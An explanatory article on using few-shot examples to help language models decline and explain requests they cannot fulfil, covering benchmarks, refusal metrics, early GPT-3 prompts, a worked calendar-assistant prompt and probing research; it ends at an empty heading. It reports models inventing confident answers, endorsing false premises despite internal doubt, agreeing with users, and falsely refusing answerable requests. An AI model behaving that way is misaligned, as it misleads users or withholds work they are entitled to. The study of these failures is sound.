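# Teaching language models with a few examples to recognise and explain requests they cannot fulfil

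## What does it mean for a model to recognise that it cannot fulfil a request?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It often writes an answer even when it cannot do what was asked. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" for their paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context or said it did not know.

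A model that recognises its limits declines requests it cannot fulfil, or asks for what is missing, while still answering those it can. Here, "recognise" means that the model's behaviour differs reliably between the two kinds of request, and implies nothing about awareness. Researchers call declining a request "abstention", whether or not the model gives a reason.

One way to encourage abstention is to use a few-shot prompt, which includes a few labelled examples. A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write, made up of the user's request and any instructions or examples placed ahead of it. If a prompt shows three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and then a fourth with no mark, a capable model will usually supply the missing one. This is called in-context learning. The examples change what the model does without changing its parameters, the billions of numbers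 set by training, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parameters. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a narrower goal, typically following instructions helpfully. Anyone can write a few-shot prompt, but fine-tuning requires data, computing power and access to the parameters.

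### Kinds of request a model cannot fulfil

Some requests are for information that no one has yet, such as who will win an election ten years from now. Others rest on a false premise. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) includes a real search query about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008. None did, because the sixth film was delayed until 2009. A request can also be sound but incomplete, as when a user asks for help with a bug but forgets to include the program.

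In other cases the request is reasonable, but the model cannot fulfil it. The model may lack the knowledge, because an obscure fact in a national archive never reached its training data or because the event happened after the training data ended. It may also lack a skill or a tool. For example, a program that can only return text cannot fulfil the request "Book a flight for me next month".

Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, concentrated on missing skills and tools. Their Infeasible Benchmark holds about 1,900 tasks that a text-only model without tools cannot carry out, and 1,850 that it can. The infeasible tasks fall into four categories:

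| Category | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Physical interaction | "Change my car tire on the side of the road" |
| Virtual interaction | "Book a flight for me next month" |
| Non-text input or output | "Translate spoken language in a video into another language" |
| Self-awareness | "Explain an instance where you surprised others with your actions" |

These labels hold only for the kind of system that Zhang and colleagues had in mind. A model with a web browser and a payment method could book the flight, and one with audio input could translate the video. The self-awareness category depends on the judgement that no study has given rigorous evidence of self-awareness in language models. By contrast, no model can fulfil a request based on a false premise, whatever its tools. Anyone writing examples for a prompt therefore has to label them for a particular model and set of tools,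 and the labels can go out of date.

Good test sets pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that differs only in the detail that makes it answerable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?*, built a benchmark called UnknownBench largely on this plan. Its questions include why human blood is colourless and why it is red, as well as what the capital is of France and of Eprurg, a country that does not exist. Such pairs make it harder for a model to score well by reacting only to topic or phrasing.

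### "Cannot" and "should not"

Models also decline requests that they could fulfil, because a developer has decided they should not. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals into 16 categories after examining thousands of them in public training data. Their "should not" family covers requests that are illegal, invade someone's privacy, seek dangerous information or explicit content, or conflict with the instructions of the business running the system. The "cannot" family has four main branches: modalities (the channels through which a model receives and produces information), skills, invalid premises and missing information. Missing information includes facts nobody knows and facts the model never learned.

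A model cannot fulfil a request if it is unable to do what is asked, as opposed to being able but declining. Ability is usually a matter of fact, which an experimenter can check by having the model try, while whether the model should help depends on policy, about which people can reasonably disagree. The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to the reason for it, since a model can say "I can't help with that" in either case.

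The families overlap. A text-only model asked for a gory picture has a reason from each to decline. Reasons also overlap within the "cannot" family. Von Recum and colleagues imagine a user who wants π to 10<sup>30</sup> digits as a video with one digit per frame, which requires both skills and an output channel that the model lacks. They concluded that no set of intuitive categories could be mutually exclusive, and allowed a refusal to carry several labels. This matters for judging a model's stated reason for declining, because more than one reason may be correct.

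### Why models answer by default

Part of the cause lies in pre-training, and it would remain even if the training text contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove this by linking text generation to a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that labels a statement valid when its probability is high enough. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this classification task, less some small correction terms. Where statements follow a pattern, as in spelling, classification is easy and the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

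The proof applies to a model that has only been pre-trained and whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data. It does not show that falsehoods are inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would produce none. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but it often discourages abstaining. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model only on completed tasks conditions it to complete tasks. Such data also gives the model no practice in declining. Many developers then train the model on human ratings of its answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and the model learns this preference. This stage also encourages the model to agree with the user, which is a problem when the user's premise is false.

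Most of the tests developers use to choose between models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* includes figures that show how this scoring can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so the older model looks slightly better. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

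Say a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average by answering only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues stated equivalent stakes in their prompts to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but they remained badly overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, every one scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

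### Measuring recognition

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 200 of them unanswerable. It declines 150 of those, and also 80 of the 800 it could have answered.

| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Answerable | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unanswerable requests that the model declines, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable requests that it declines, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of its refusals that were right, here 150 of 230, or about 65%.

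Recall means little without the false refusal rate, because a model that declines everything has a recall of 100%. Precision also depends on the mix of requests. With the same recall and false refusal rate, precision would rise to 88% if half of the 1,000 requests were unanswerable, and fall to 45% if only a tenth were. Many benchmarks split their questions evenly between answerable and unanswerable, so their precision figures will be too high for settings where most requests are answerable.

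The July 2023 version of GPT-4 was the best of the 11 models that Liu and colleagues tested on UnknownBench, with a recall of 65%, and it declined 12% of the answerable questions. Newer models vary widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on invented microbe names, with a prompt that expressly allowed "NA" as a reply. The small gpt-5-nano recognised 99.5% of the names as unknown, while llama-3.2-3b-instruct recognised only 8%.

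Results on nonsense questions are similarly mixed. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that on a benchmark called BullshitBench, models from every developer went along with the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began to push back in more than 70% of cases. Arena describes the current version as 100 nonsense questions, with three other models grading the answers. Because the set contains no sensible questions, it measures only recall, or how often a model catches nonsense, and not how often it wrongly rejects a sensible question.

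*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, reports the opposite imbalance. The model declined fewer than 1% of 150 answerable questions but answered 69% of 110 questions with false premises.

A question may have an answer that the model does not know, and then the model is right to decline. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by asking twice. The model first answers or abstains, and whenever it abstains, it must then guess. If the guess is right, the abstention withheld a correct answer. In a test on little-known facts, GPT-5 mini was told to say "I don't know" when uncertain. It abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right.

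Two further measures apply when a model states how confident it is. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to requests the model can fulfil than to those it cannot. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request the model can fulfil gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it cannot. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

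A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. In the example above, suppose the model could fulfil all 800 answerable requests and reported 80% confidence on every one of the 1,000. Its calibration would be perfect, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help to decide which requests to decline. Likewise, a model that only becomes more cautious declines more requests, both answerable and unanswerable, and discriminates no better than before.

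How well models distinguish feasible from infeasible requests depends heavily on why a request is infeasible. In 2024, GPT-4 reached an AUROC of about 0.97 when asked to rate whether tasks in the Infeasible Benchmark were feasible. A task such as dusting a bookshelf is easy to recognise as infeasible because it clearly requires a body. False premises are much harder to detect because the wording of the question gives few signs of them. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small open models from 2024 on real Reddit questions, half of which contained a false presupposition. The models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.49 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. When the models were asked directly whether the premise was sound, the best scored 0.67. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations did somewhat better, at 0.69 to 0.78, so the activations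 contained some information about the false premises that the models' answers did not show.

Models that reason at length before answering have narrowed this gap only a little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested systems including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning on, the systems left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article supporting the claim. The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before endorsing the claim. The paper also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that reasoning models abstain less on unanswerable questions.

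## How is such a prompt written, and what did the first attempts show?

The idea of showing a model its limits by example dates from July 2020, when OpenAI was letting a small group of outsiders try GPT-3. The model had only been pre-trained, so it continued whatever text it received. To get answers from it, users put a few questions and answers ahead of their own question. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker used the prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 got many trivia questions right, but it also replied that the sun has one eye, that jumping from Hawaii to seventeen takes two rainbows, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

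Every example question in that prompt was followed by an answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied to Lacker on Twitter that the opening text has to set out what the AI in the conversation can and cannot do, because GPT-3 predicts what that AI would say, right or wrong. He added a prelude describing a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI", which answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and two nonsense questions followed by that reply. With this prompt, GPT-3 began to reject nonsense questions.

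The writer Gwern, who called these "uncertainty prompts", concluded from such cases that a good output proves a model can do something, but a bad one does not prove that it cannot, because a different prompt might succeed. Lacker's results showed how GPT-3 behaved after five answered questions, but not whether it could tell sense from nonsense.

### Sabeti's test

Cammarata had tried only a few prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea with a longer prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). It kept the prelude and had 13 examples. Eight were sensible questions with answers, and five were nonsense questions, such as "What is the square root of banana?" and "Where do rocks learn to play piano?", with the reply "yo be real".

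Sabeti put one new question at a time at the end of the prompt. He set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so that GPT-3 always gave its most probable reply. When he tried Cammarata's shorter prompt with "How many bonks are in a quoit?", the most probable first word was "yo", at 36%. The next most probable was "A", at 17.5%, which led to "A quoit has two bonks."

| Kind of question | Example | Result |
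|---|---|---|
| Common facts | "What is the capital of California?" | 10 of 10 accepted |
| Less common or more complicated | "How many Pizza Huts are there in California?" | 8 of 10 accepted |
| Physically impossible acts | "Can I walk to Mars?" | 6 of 6 accepted |
| Unknowable | "What have I got in my pocket?" | 5 of 10 accepted |
| Nonsense | "How much does red weigh?" | 14 of 15 rejected |

In all, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it failed to reject was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people sometimes ask in earnest. "Accepted" means that GPT-3 tried to answer, even if its answer was wrong, as when it said that a person can walk to Mars.

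How to score the replies to unknowable questions depends on the purpose of the prompt. Sabeti classed "What's Larry Page's gmail password?" as sensible, so he counted "yo be real" as a mistake. For a user who only wants to avoid invented answers, the same reply was a success, since GPT-3 could not have answered correctly. If all ten unknowable questions count as unanswerable, GPT-3's recall was 19 of 25, or 76%, and its false refusal rate was 2 of 26, or 8%. It still answered some unknowable questions, saying for example that the New York Yankees would win the World Series in 2055.

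These are small samples. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 14 out of 15 is about 70% to 99%. Sabeti also chose both the examples and the test questions himself.

He also found two faults in the prompt. One led GPT-3 to reject "How does a computer hard drive work?", giving "yo" twice the probability of the next most likely first word. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, so the word had become a cue for rejection. He added two sensible "How" questions with answers, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered the hard-drive question, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most probable first words. The score of 10 out of 10 for common facts includes this repair; without it, the score was 9.

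The other fault appeared when Sabeti rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight rewrites, including "How do you spackle a wall?", "Where do people learn to play piano?" and all three questions about rainbows in Hawaii. It could tell similar questions apart when none of them were in the prompt. For example, it rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has, but correctly gave the number for a chicken and a spider. However, it tended to reject anything that resembled a nonsense example from the prompt, and none of those examples had a sensible counterpart there to show the difference.

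### Davis's test: nonsense or merely unusual?

In 2022, a user of the forum LessWrong reported that GPT-3 could often pick out nonsense questions when given only an instruction and no examples. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones instead. He also pointed out that the reply "yo be real" is ambiguous, because a person might say it to a nonsense question or to a sensible question that nobody could expect them to answer.

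Davis therefore asked for three kinds of reply: an answer if GPT-3 could answer correctly, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 could not, and "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. His prompt gave one example of each. The questions were, in the same order, who wrote the Gettysburg Address, what Abraham Lincoln's barber was called, and how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud.

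As Davis had predicted, GPT-3 rejected some meaningful questions as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also replied "I don't know" to easy questions, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's licence. It answered seven of about 25 questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably, and stressed that the sample was very small.

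He also ran some of the questions with the original two-way instruction, which did not offer "I don't know" as an option. GPT-3 now gave wrong answers to the questions it had answered with "I don't know", so the extra option had turned those errors into abstentions. It gave the same reply as before to the questions it had called nonsense.

The results are consistent with Davis's suspicion but do not settle whether it is right. His only example of nonsense joined two unrelated things, sound and clouds, and the question about paintings and hot dog stands does the same. GPT-3 may have picked up that pattern from the example, but a prompt with only one example per label cannot show whether it did. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) raises a similar worry. It distinguishes odd sentences that make sense in the right context from pure nonsense such as "settling dog transparent",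 and warns that a model relying too heavily on how likely a sentence is will wrongly treat both as nonsense.

Nonsense tests for newer models are harder. The questions in BullshitBench use real technical terms in a plausible structure, so models can no longer recognise them by their strange wording. Arena reports that the share of questions a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%. Examples made of invented words would probably do little to help a model recognise such questions.

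### A worked example: the calendar assistant

Suppose a developer is building an assistant with one tool, which reads the user's own calendar. The assistant cannot send email, change the calendar or see anyone else's. The prompt could begin with these instructions:

> You help one user with their calendar, which you can read but not change. You cannot read anyone else's calendar or send messages, but you can write text for the user to send. For each request, first state in one sentence what it needs and whether you have that. Then write "can do" or "cannot do", followed by your reply. If you cannot do what was asked, offer the nearest thing you can do. You will be able to fulfil most requests. The examples use an invented calendar with two entries: a budget review on Thursday from 2 pm to 3 pm, and a dentist's appointment on Friday at 10 am.

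Six examples follow, in this order:

| Request | Explanation | Label | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send Priya an email with the time of Thursday's budget review. | The calendar gives the time, but I have no tool for sending email. | Cannot do | I can't send email, but I can draft it for you. |
| Draft Priya an email with the time of Thursday's budget review. | The calendar gives the time, and I can write a draft without any other tool. | Can do | "Hi Priya, the budget review is on Thursday at 2 pm." |
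| When does Thursday's budget review end? | The calendar has a budget review on Thursday and gives its end time. | Can do | It ends at 3 pm. |
| When does Friday's budget review end? | The calendar has no budget review on Friday, so there is no end time to give. | Cannot do | There is no budget review on Friday. Thursday's ends at 3 pm. |
| Is Priya free at 4 pm on Friday? | This needs Priya's calendar, and I can read only yours. | Cannot do | I can't see Priya's calendar. You are free then, so you could suggest the time to her. |
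| Am I free at 4 pm on Friday? | This needs only your calendar, which has nothing at that time. | Can do | Yes, you have nothing planned then. |

The user's real calendar and new request come last.

### Why the prompt takes this form

The prompt's instructions cover limits that the examples don't show, such as being unable to change the calendar. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always giving clear instructions along with examples, since a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests the order used here: the assistant's purpose, then instructions, examples and background information.

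The best order can vary between models. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models and found that placing the examples at the start of the prompt gave the most stable results and the highest accuracy, with gains of up to six percentage points. Smaller models were the most sensitive to position. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide from the developer of Claude, recommends placing long documents above both instructions and examples, though the calendar here is only a few lines long. It also advises wrapping each example in tags so that the model can tell examples from instructions. In this prompt, tags would also help separate the invented calendar from the real one.

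The requests to send and to draft an email are a matched pair, differing only in the word that determines whether the assistant can help. Names, days and the topic of email appear in both kinds of request, so none of them reliably predicts the label. Sabeti's prompt lacked such pairs, which probably explains why GPT-3 rejected sensible questions about pianos and rainbows.

A simple way to write a pair is to take a request the assistant can fulfil and change one detail. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models decline questions about a supplied text, includes many ways to make such changes, such as asking why John stopped attending meetings when the text states that he never attended any, or asking where a living person was buried.

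The developer should then look for words that appear only in the requests the assistant declines or only in those it fulfils. If the false-premise request were the only one to mention Friday, the model might learn to decline requests about Fridays, so the pair about being free at 4 pm mentions Friday too. "Send" still appears only in a request that the assistant declines, so the developer should test a harmless request containing it, such as "When am I due to send the slides?"

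Each pair shows a different obstacle: a missing tool, a false premise and missing information. Three pairs about email would teach the assistant about email and perhaps little else. Anthropic advises making examples varied enough that the model does not learn unintended patterns. The set above stays the same for every request, which is the simplest arrangement, but some systems choose examples for each new request by their similarity to it.

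Half of the examples are answerable. Boonstra's *Prompt Engineering* advises mixing the classes when examples teach a model to classify. An even split could suggest that half of all real requests are impossible, so the instructions state that the assistant will be able to fulfil most of them. A developer who still sees too many false refusals could add more answerable examples, as Sabeti did for "How".

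The prompt keeps the two examples in each pair together, which makes the contrast between them easy to see. Two "can do" examples are adjacent, as are two "cannot do" examples, so the labels do not simply alternate. There is no evidence that this order is best, but a developer can check its effect by reversing the examples and rerunning the same tests.

Unintended patterns in examples matter less for some large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always in the same position, and measured how much accuracy varied when that position changed. Adding five examples increased the gap in accuracy between positions from 15 to 57 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, and from about 2 to 10 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The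 researchers mention an uneven spread of correct answers among the examples as one possible cause. The study did not test refusals, but an unbalanced set of "cannot do" examples could have a similar effect.

The explanation comes before the label because a model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation can influence the label only if it comes first. An explanation written after the label may just justify a choice the model has already made. In Google Cloud's prompt template, every example likewise gives the input, then the thoughts, then the output.

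Li and colleagues' results give this order some indirect support. When the five examples included reasoning before the answer, the gap fell from 57 points to 5.5 for Qwen3-1.7B but rose from 2 to 8 for GPT-5.2. The order of the visible text may matter less for the many newer models that reason before they answer anyway. For these models, Anthropic suggests putting sample reasoning inside the examples, which Claude will then imitate in its own reasoning. Explanations also make every reply longer, and experiments are needed to show whether they improve decisions enough to justify the extra length.

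A refusal that gives a specific reason helps the user see what to do next, such as sending the draft, checking the day or asking Priya. It is also easier for a developer to check, by comparing the reason with the real obstacle. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" would fit all three unanswerable examples without explaining any of them. "Yo be real" had the weakness that Davis identified, because it was the reply both to nonsense questions and to questions the model didn't know the answer to. *RefusalBench* avoids this by giving each kind of obstacle its own refusal code, including one for false premises.

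Asking for a specific reason can have a drawback. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 matched pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, a changed value or assumption made one version physically impossible. Models could reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem might be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies.

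The researchers later retested four models from one provider, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Because the label and the request for an explanation changed together, the retest does not show which change mattered. It also used instructions without worked examples. The results are still a good reason to test a prompt like the calendar one on both halves of new matched pairs.

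### When developers recommend examples

Developers' guidance on examples has become more cautious as models have improved. Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude and recommends three to five, fewer than the six used here. Google Cloud suggests experimenting with the number, because too few may have no effect and too many can make a model copy them too closely.

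OpenAI's advice leans more towards using no examples. One of its help pages recommends starting without them, adding a few if that fails, and fine-tuning only if both fail. In early 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison, the company advised that reasoning models often need no examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. In a sample of the company's own coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut the amount of text processed by 41% to 66%. The guide does advise keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. The calendar examples would qualify if, for instance, the assistant had claimed to send emails when given only the written instructions.

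OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to the company's newest models, relies on written instructions and gives no advice on few-shot examples. Some of its suggested instructions tell the model to make reasonable assumptions and avoid stopping early. A developer who combines these instructions with the calendar examples should state which takes priority, since a model told to keep going may be slower to decline.

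GPT-6.2 also does not let developers set the temperature or see word probabilities, both of which Sabeti used. Developers can no longer see directly how close the model came to the opposite decision, but they can send the same request several times and count the refusals. For the calendar assistant, a useful test set would include ordinary requests, sensible requests that closely resemble the unanswerable examples, and a request that is unanswerable for a reason the prompt does not show, such as "Will Thursday's budget review overrun?" The developer should run the set with the instructions alone, then with the examples added, and compare recall and the false refusal rate.

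## Why can a handful of examples change what a model admits it cannot do?

Two nonsense questions, each followed by "yo be real", were enough to make GPT-3 start rejecting nonsense, although its parameters stayed the same. This kind of effect has three main explanations. The examples may select a behaviour that the model learned in training, such as saying "I don't know". They may teach it a new rule about which requests to decline. Or they may supply cues to copy, such as which words go with declining and roughly how often to decline.

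The examples in a prompt can select a behaviour, teach rules and supply cues all at once, but these have different consequences. If examples only select a behaviour, the model can decline well only where it already has the information to recognise a request it cannot fulfil. If they teach rules, a developer can tell the model about limits that its training didn't cover. If they supply cues, the model may decline more often without getting better at choosing what to decline.

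### Selecting a behaviour the model already has

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) gave an early argument for selection. It argued that a few translated sentences cannot teach a model French, so they must mainly show that the user wants a translation. A good prompt with no examples should then do about as well. In a French-to-English test, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored 33.3 when the prompt contained only the names of the two languages, colons and the French text, and 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's layout. Examples could still help, since OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 of them.

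The same reasoning applies to declining requests. Models train on quizzes in which someone answers every question, and on conversations in which people say they don't know. A prompt gives the model evidence about which kind of text to continue.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that before any examples the odds are 19 to 1 that the speaker always tries to answer rather than declines impossible requests. Suppose also that an example of someone declining an impossible request is 25 times more likely to come from a speaker who declines them. Each such example then multiplies the odds of the speaker being one who declines by 25.

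| Declined examples in the prompt | Odds that the speaker declines impossible requests | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 2 | 625 to 19, or about 33 to 1 | 97% |

Two examples are enough because they only have to select between behaviours the model already has, such as attempting every request or declining those it cannot fulfil. An example of a declined request favours the second behaviour. An answered question hardly helps select between the two, since it fits both. But it is evidence against declining everything, which examples of declined requests cannot rule out. On this account, a prompt needs both kinds of example.

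In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested how closely real models follow this arithmetic. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, up to 128 examples of answers that fit an unusual persona, such as a narcissist. The probability that the model's next answer would also fit the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as expected if evidence accumulates this way. Their Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with probabilities that had not been used to fit it.

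However, each extra example counted for less than the one before. If two examples counted as only 1.4 independent ones, for instance, the final odds in the table would be about 5 to 1 instead of 33 to 1. The researchers also chose personas that the model was unlikely to adopt by default, and these could take dozens of examples to establish. Declining is more ordinary, so it may need fewer examples, but the researchers did not test this.

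### Does the model already have the information?

Selecting the right behaviour helps only if the model can tell which requests are impossible. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for this information inside the models Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML. They gave each model a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer.

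As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a separate, simple classifier trained to predict one fact from those numbers. The researchers recorded the last layer's hidden state for the first token of each of the model's replies to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe learned a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum was high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones. The researchers then tested the probe on new questions, without changing the language model.

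They scored both the models and the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, here out of 100. When the prompt did not mention that a question might be unanswerable, the models' replies scored between 6 and 46. The probes scored between 75 and 90, so the hidden states often contained the information that a question was unanswerable even when the model invented an answer. Probes of the first layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context, scored at most 48.

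A hint in the prompt greatly changed the models' behaviour but had little effect on what the probes could detect. On real Google searches, telling Flan-T5 that a question might be unanswerable raised its score from 6 to 86, while the probe scored 86 with or without the hint.

Examples had a similar effect to the hint. With two answered examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 scored 53 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Replacing one of them with an unanswerable example raised the score to 89. Keeping both answered examples and adding a written instruction instead raised it to 91. That instruction only allows the reply "unanswerable" and does not teach a model how to spot unanswerable questions, so its success is good evidence for selection. The effect was much smaller for OPT-IML on questions that required several steps of reasoning, where an unanswerable example raised the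 score only from 5 to 8.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check whether Flan-UL2 used this information, Slobodkin and colleagues altered its hidden states so that a linear probe could no longer separate the two kinds of question. The model's own score fell from 50 to 31, so it had been using at least some of that information.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, intervened more directly in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Pushing the hidden states far along this direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. Pushing them the opposite way cut these rates to 19% and 2%. The direction therefore controls how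 readily the models decline questions in general, as well as signalling when to decline.

The same direction also helped identify questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus, with F1 scores of 71 to 79. It did worse on false premises, at 59 to 62. Both results required a new cut-off between "answerable" and "unanswerable" for each set of questions. The weak result for false premises fits what Wagner found, although tests with the FalseQA question set suggest that models often have the knowledge to tell that such premises are false.

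Reasoning models show a similar gap between what they register and what they do. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on flawed maths problems, many of which lacked a necessary fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution. They did so on only 17% to 54% of the 284 unanswerable problems. On the rest, they made up what was missing or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit. Yet probes could distinguish unanswerable from answerable problems more and more accurately as the reasoning went on. By the end, their accuracy mostly exceeded 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

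The researchers then had a program insert a warning whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable. The warning told the model that information might be missing and not to guess. With this system, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74% of the unanswerable problems, up from 21%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 70% to 67%. Because the probe controlled when the warning appeared, this result does not show that a fixed prompt would work as well.

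All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small, because outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of closed commercial systems. It shows that a model can have useful information about whether a question is answerable and still answer one that isn't, but not that hidden states contain such information for every kind of limit.

### Learning a new rule

Selection cannot fully explain how the calendar assistant recognises its limits, because the model could not have learned in training that this particular assistant can read the user's calendar but not Priya's. It has to learn this from the prompt.

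In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT to separate "task recognition", in which examples help a model identify a task it already knows, from "task learning", in which the model picks up a link between inputs and labels that it had not seen in training. Recognition alone gave useful results, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning emerged as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples.

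Later work has found signs of this division inside models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. One group of heads moved the hidden state towards the task's labels, and another moved it towards the correct label among them. In the calendar prompt, the first group would move the hidden state towards "can do" and "cannot do", and the second would move it towards the correct one of the two.

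Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, reached a similar conclusion by copying internal activations from one run of a model into another. Across nine models, copying from one set of components always transferred the type of task. Copying from a different part of the network transferred the specific links between inputs and outputs 62% of the time.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies a possible mechanism for recognition, a circuit called a "task recognition head". Early layers gather evidence from the examples, the model pools it into a single internal summary of the task, and later layers use the summary to process the new input. The circuit can also handle some tasks that were not in training, but only under strict conditions.

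None of these studies tested declining, but they make it plausible that the same prompt can both select a behaviour the model already knows, such as declining, and teach it a new limit, such as whose calendar the assistant can read.

### Copying labels and proportions

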